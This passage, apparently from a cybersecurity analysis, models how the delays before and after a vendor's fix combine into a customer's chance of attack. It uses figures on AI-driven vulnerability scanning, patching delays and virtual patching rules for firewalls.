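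In Zou's newer data, NOVA's 14,090 findings had 85 public matches, or 0.6%, most of them published two to eight weeks later. If NOVA found its flaws at an even pace over two months and Unit 42 checked the records at the end, the average flaw had one month to turn up elsewhere. A rate of 0.6% a month is about 7% a year, which is close to the RAND estimate, even though far more people now have the tools to look for flaws.

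Most of NOVA's projects were small packages that few others would bother to scan, so the overlap rate for popular software is probably higher. Wiz's account of finding the PHP2Shell flaws some weeks after Calif did is consistent with this. The 0.6% overlap shows that somebody else is scanning open-source software. Zou infers that many organisations now are, but an overlap that small would be just as likely if only a few were.

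The figure is almost no evidence of what attackers know. If attackers had privately found 700 of NOVA's flaws, or 5%, they would not have published them, and Zou would still have counted 85. Honest researchers also keep flaws private until there is a fix, so another company that checked its findings against public records in July would have missed nearly everything NOVA had found.

Evidence that attackers already knew about a flaw usually comes later, when somebody investigates a break-in. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days between an espionage group's break-in and its discovery. The espionage malware BRICKSTORM stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days. Some flaws that vendors fixed in the autumn of 2026 may therefore turn out in 2027 to have been zero-days.

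### A simple model of exposure

A short calculation shows how the time before a fix and the time after it combine. Suppose attacks that would succeed against a particular customer arrive at an average rate of h a month. The customer has to escape attack on every day of the period, and multiplying all those daily chances gives a probability of exp(−h·T) of getting through T months unharmed. The rate changes when the vendor releases the fix, so the chance of an attack before the customer installs it is

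1 − exp(−(h0·T0 + h1·T1))

Here h0 is the monthly attack rate before the release, and T0 is the patch lag, the number of months between the vendor learning of the flaw and shipping the fix. After the release, these become h1 and T1.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for firewall flaws. Let h0 be 0.01 and T0 be 3 months, about the length of a 90-day deadline. Let h1 be 0.5, for a flaw that attackers badly want, and T1 be 1.8 months, which is Zou's 55 days. The sum in the exponent is 0.03 + 0.9 = 0.93, so the chance of an attack is about 61%. If the customer installs the fix in three days, T1 is 0.1 months and the chance falls to about 8%.

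With these numbers, releasing a fix sooner barely lowers the chance of attack. Even a fix released on the day the vendor learns of the flaw leaves a 59% chance. Releasing the fix two months earlier helps as much as installing it 1.2 days earlier, so a vendor makes things worse if it rushes out a bad fix that customers then wait an extra week to install because they don't trust it.

On the same numbers, scanning for the flaw can leave a customer more likely to be attacked than never looking for it. Suppose nobody had scanned the firewall and the flaw had stayed in it for five years, until the customer replaced the device. With h0 at 0.01 a month, the chance of an attack is 45%, compared with 61% for a customer who takes 55 days to install a published fix. Scanning lowers the chance of an attack only if h0 is above roughly 0.016. At 0.05, the chance is 95% if the flaw is left alone and 65%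 if it is fixed.

The case for scanning therefore depends partly on attackers getting better at finding flaws themselves, and Forescout's cheap scans suggest they can. It also depends on customers patching quickly, since anyone who installs the fix in three days is better off with scanning even at the lower rate.

#### When the rates are not constant

In the model, an attack is as likely on day 50 as on day 2. Pogorelec reports that 71% of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week of disclosure. The next table keeps the total risk over 55 days the same but puts 71% of it in the first week.

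| Days to install the fix | Chance of attack, constant rate | Chance of attack, most risk in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 61% | 61% |
| 43 | 52% | 58% |
| 30 | 41% | 55% |
| 7 | 13% | 49% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |

If the risk comes early, a hospital that cuts its patching delay from 55 days to 30 gains very little. Almost all of the benefit comes from acting within the first few days, which is hard when a firewall has to go offline for the update.

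The second column of results may be too pessimistic, though. Rapid7 measured when attacks on each flaw began, but most customers are not the first victim. The first known GlobalProtect attacks came in May, but ransomware groups were still using the flaw in October. For an ordinary company, the risk may have risen after the first month.

The rate before release also varies. For PHP2Shell, it was probably low from August until the rumours of 19 October and then jumped, days before many firewalls had a fix. In the model, those few days would count at the higher rate.

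The rate after release may also be climbing. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers are using groups of AI agents to speed up their break-ins. But AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's threat intelligence, thinks AI discovery has exploded but attacks have not, and that people confuse the two.

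#### When flaws and customers differ

A rate of 0.5 a month can't apply to every flaw, since attackers use only about one in 431. Suppose half of the flaws in a release have a rate of 1 a month after the fix and the other half have a rate of zero. The average rate is still 0.5, but the average chance of attack over 1.8 months is 43%, not 61%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the flaws with the higher rate, so a customer who knows which fixes address them can install those first. Withholding details, as Fortinet did, makes this harder.

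Customers differ just as much, and a single average patch lag hides the difference. At an attack rate of 0.5, a customer who has still not installed the fix after a year would almost certainly be attacked, while one who installed it on the first day would face little risk from the flaw.

### Virtual patching

Virtual patches, which are rules that block attacks on a flaw, could shorten the exposed period because the customer doesn't have to install anything on the vulnerable system. Vendors usually write these rules after a flaw becomes public. Palo Alto Networks now also sells rules meant to work before then, based on flaws that NOVA finds and flaws that other software makers report to the company in confidence. Fierce Network reports that these rules arrive within hours, without a restart, in a form meant to hide the flaw from anyone who studies them.

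In the model, a rule that blocks 90% of attacks from the day of the fix cuts the chance of an attack from 61% to 11%. A rule that blocks half of them cuts it only to 38%. The company's promise of a "near-zero window of exposure" therefore depends heavily on how well the rules work, and no independent test appears to have measured that for the new product.

Putting a rule in place before disclosure adds little protection. If the same 90% rule were also in place for the three months before the fix, the chance would fall from 11% to 9%. An early rule helps much more when attackers already know about the flaw. PHP2Shell is the best example so far, because some customers got a rule several hours before PHP released its fix, though nobody has reported how many attacks the rule stopped.

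Palo Alto Networks' account of the problem also makes its product look more necessary than it is. Rich Campagna, a senior vice president, told Fierce Network that a patch takes 30 to 90 days to appear after a flaw is disclosed, and that companies then need another 55 days to install it. But vendors normally publish a flaw and its fix together, and in all five cases in the first table at least some customers had a fix within five days of the details being published. Patches can take as long as Campagna described, as they did for some GlobalProtect app versions.

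For a firewall's owner, the biggest limit of virtual patching is that it works better for the machines behind the firewall than for the firewall itself. This is why customers had to reroute management traffic during the PHP2Shell attacks. Encrypted traffic and altered attacks can also get past the rules.

Logic bugs are even harder to block with a rule. A rule can look for an overlong user name or a command hidden in a web request, but a forged GlobalProtect cookie arrives encrypted and looks like any other, and the SonicWall attacker sends a correct password. To write a rule that blocks these logins, the vendor would need to know what the login program should have checked, and it could then fix the program instead. Logic bugs and missing permission checks made up much of what NOVA and Palo Alto Networks' own scans found, so virtual patching may be weakest against the kind of flaw that AI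 has made easier to find.

For those flaws, changing a setting can protect better than adding a rule. For example, a separate certificate would have stopped the GlobalProtect attacks.
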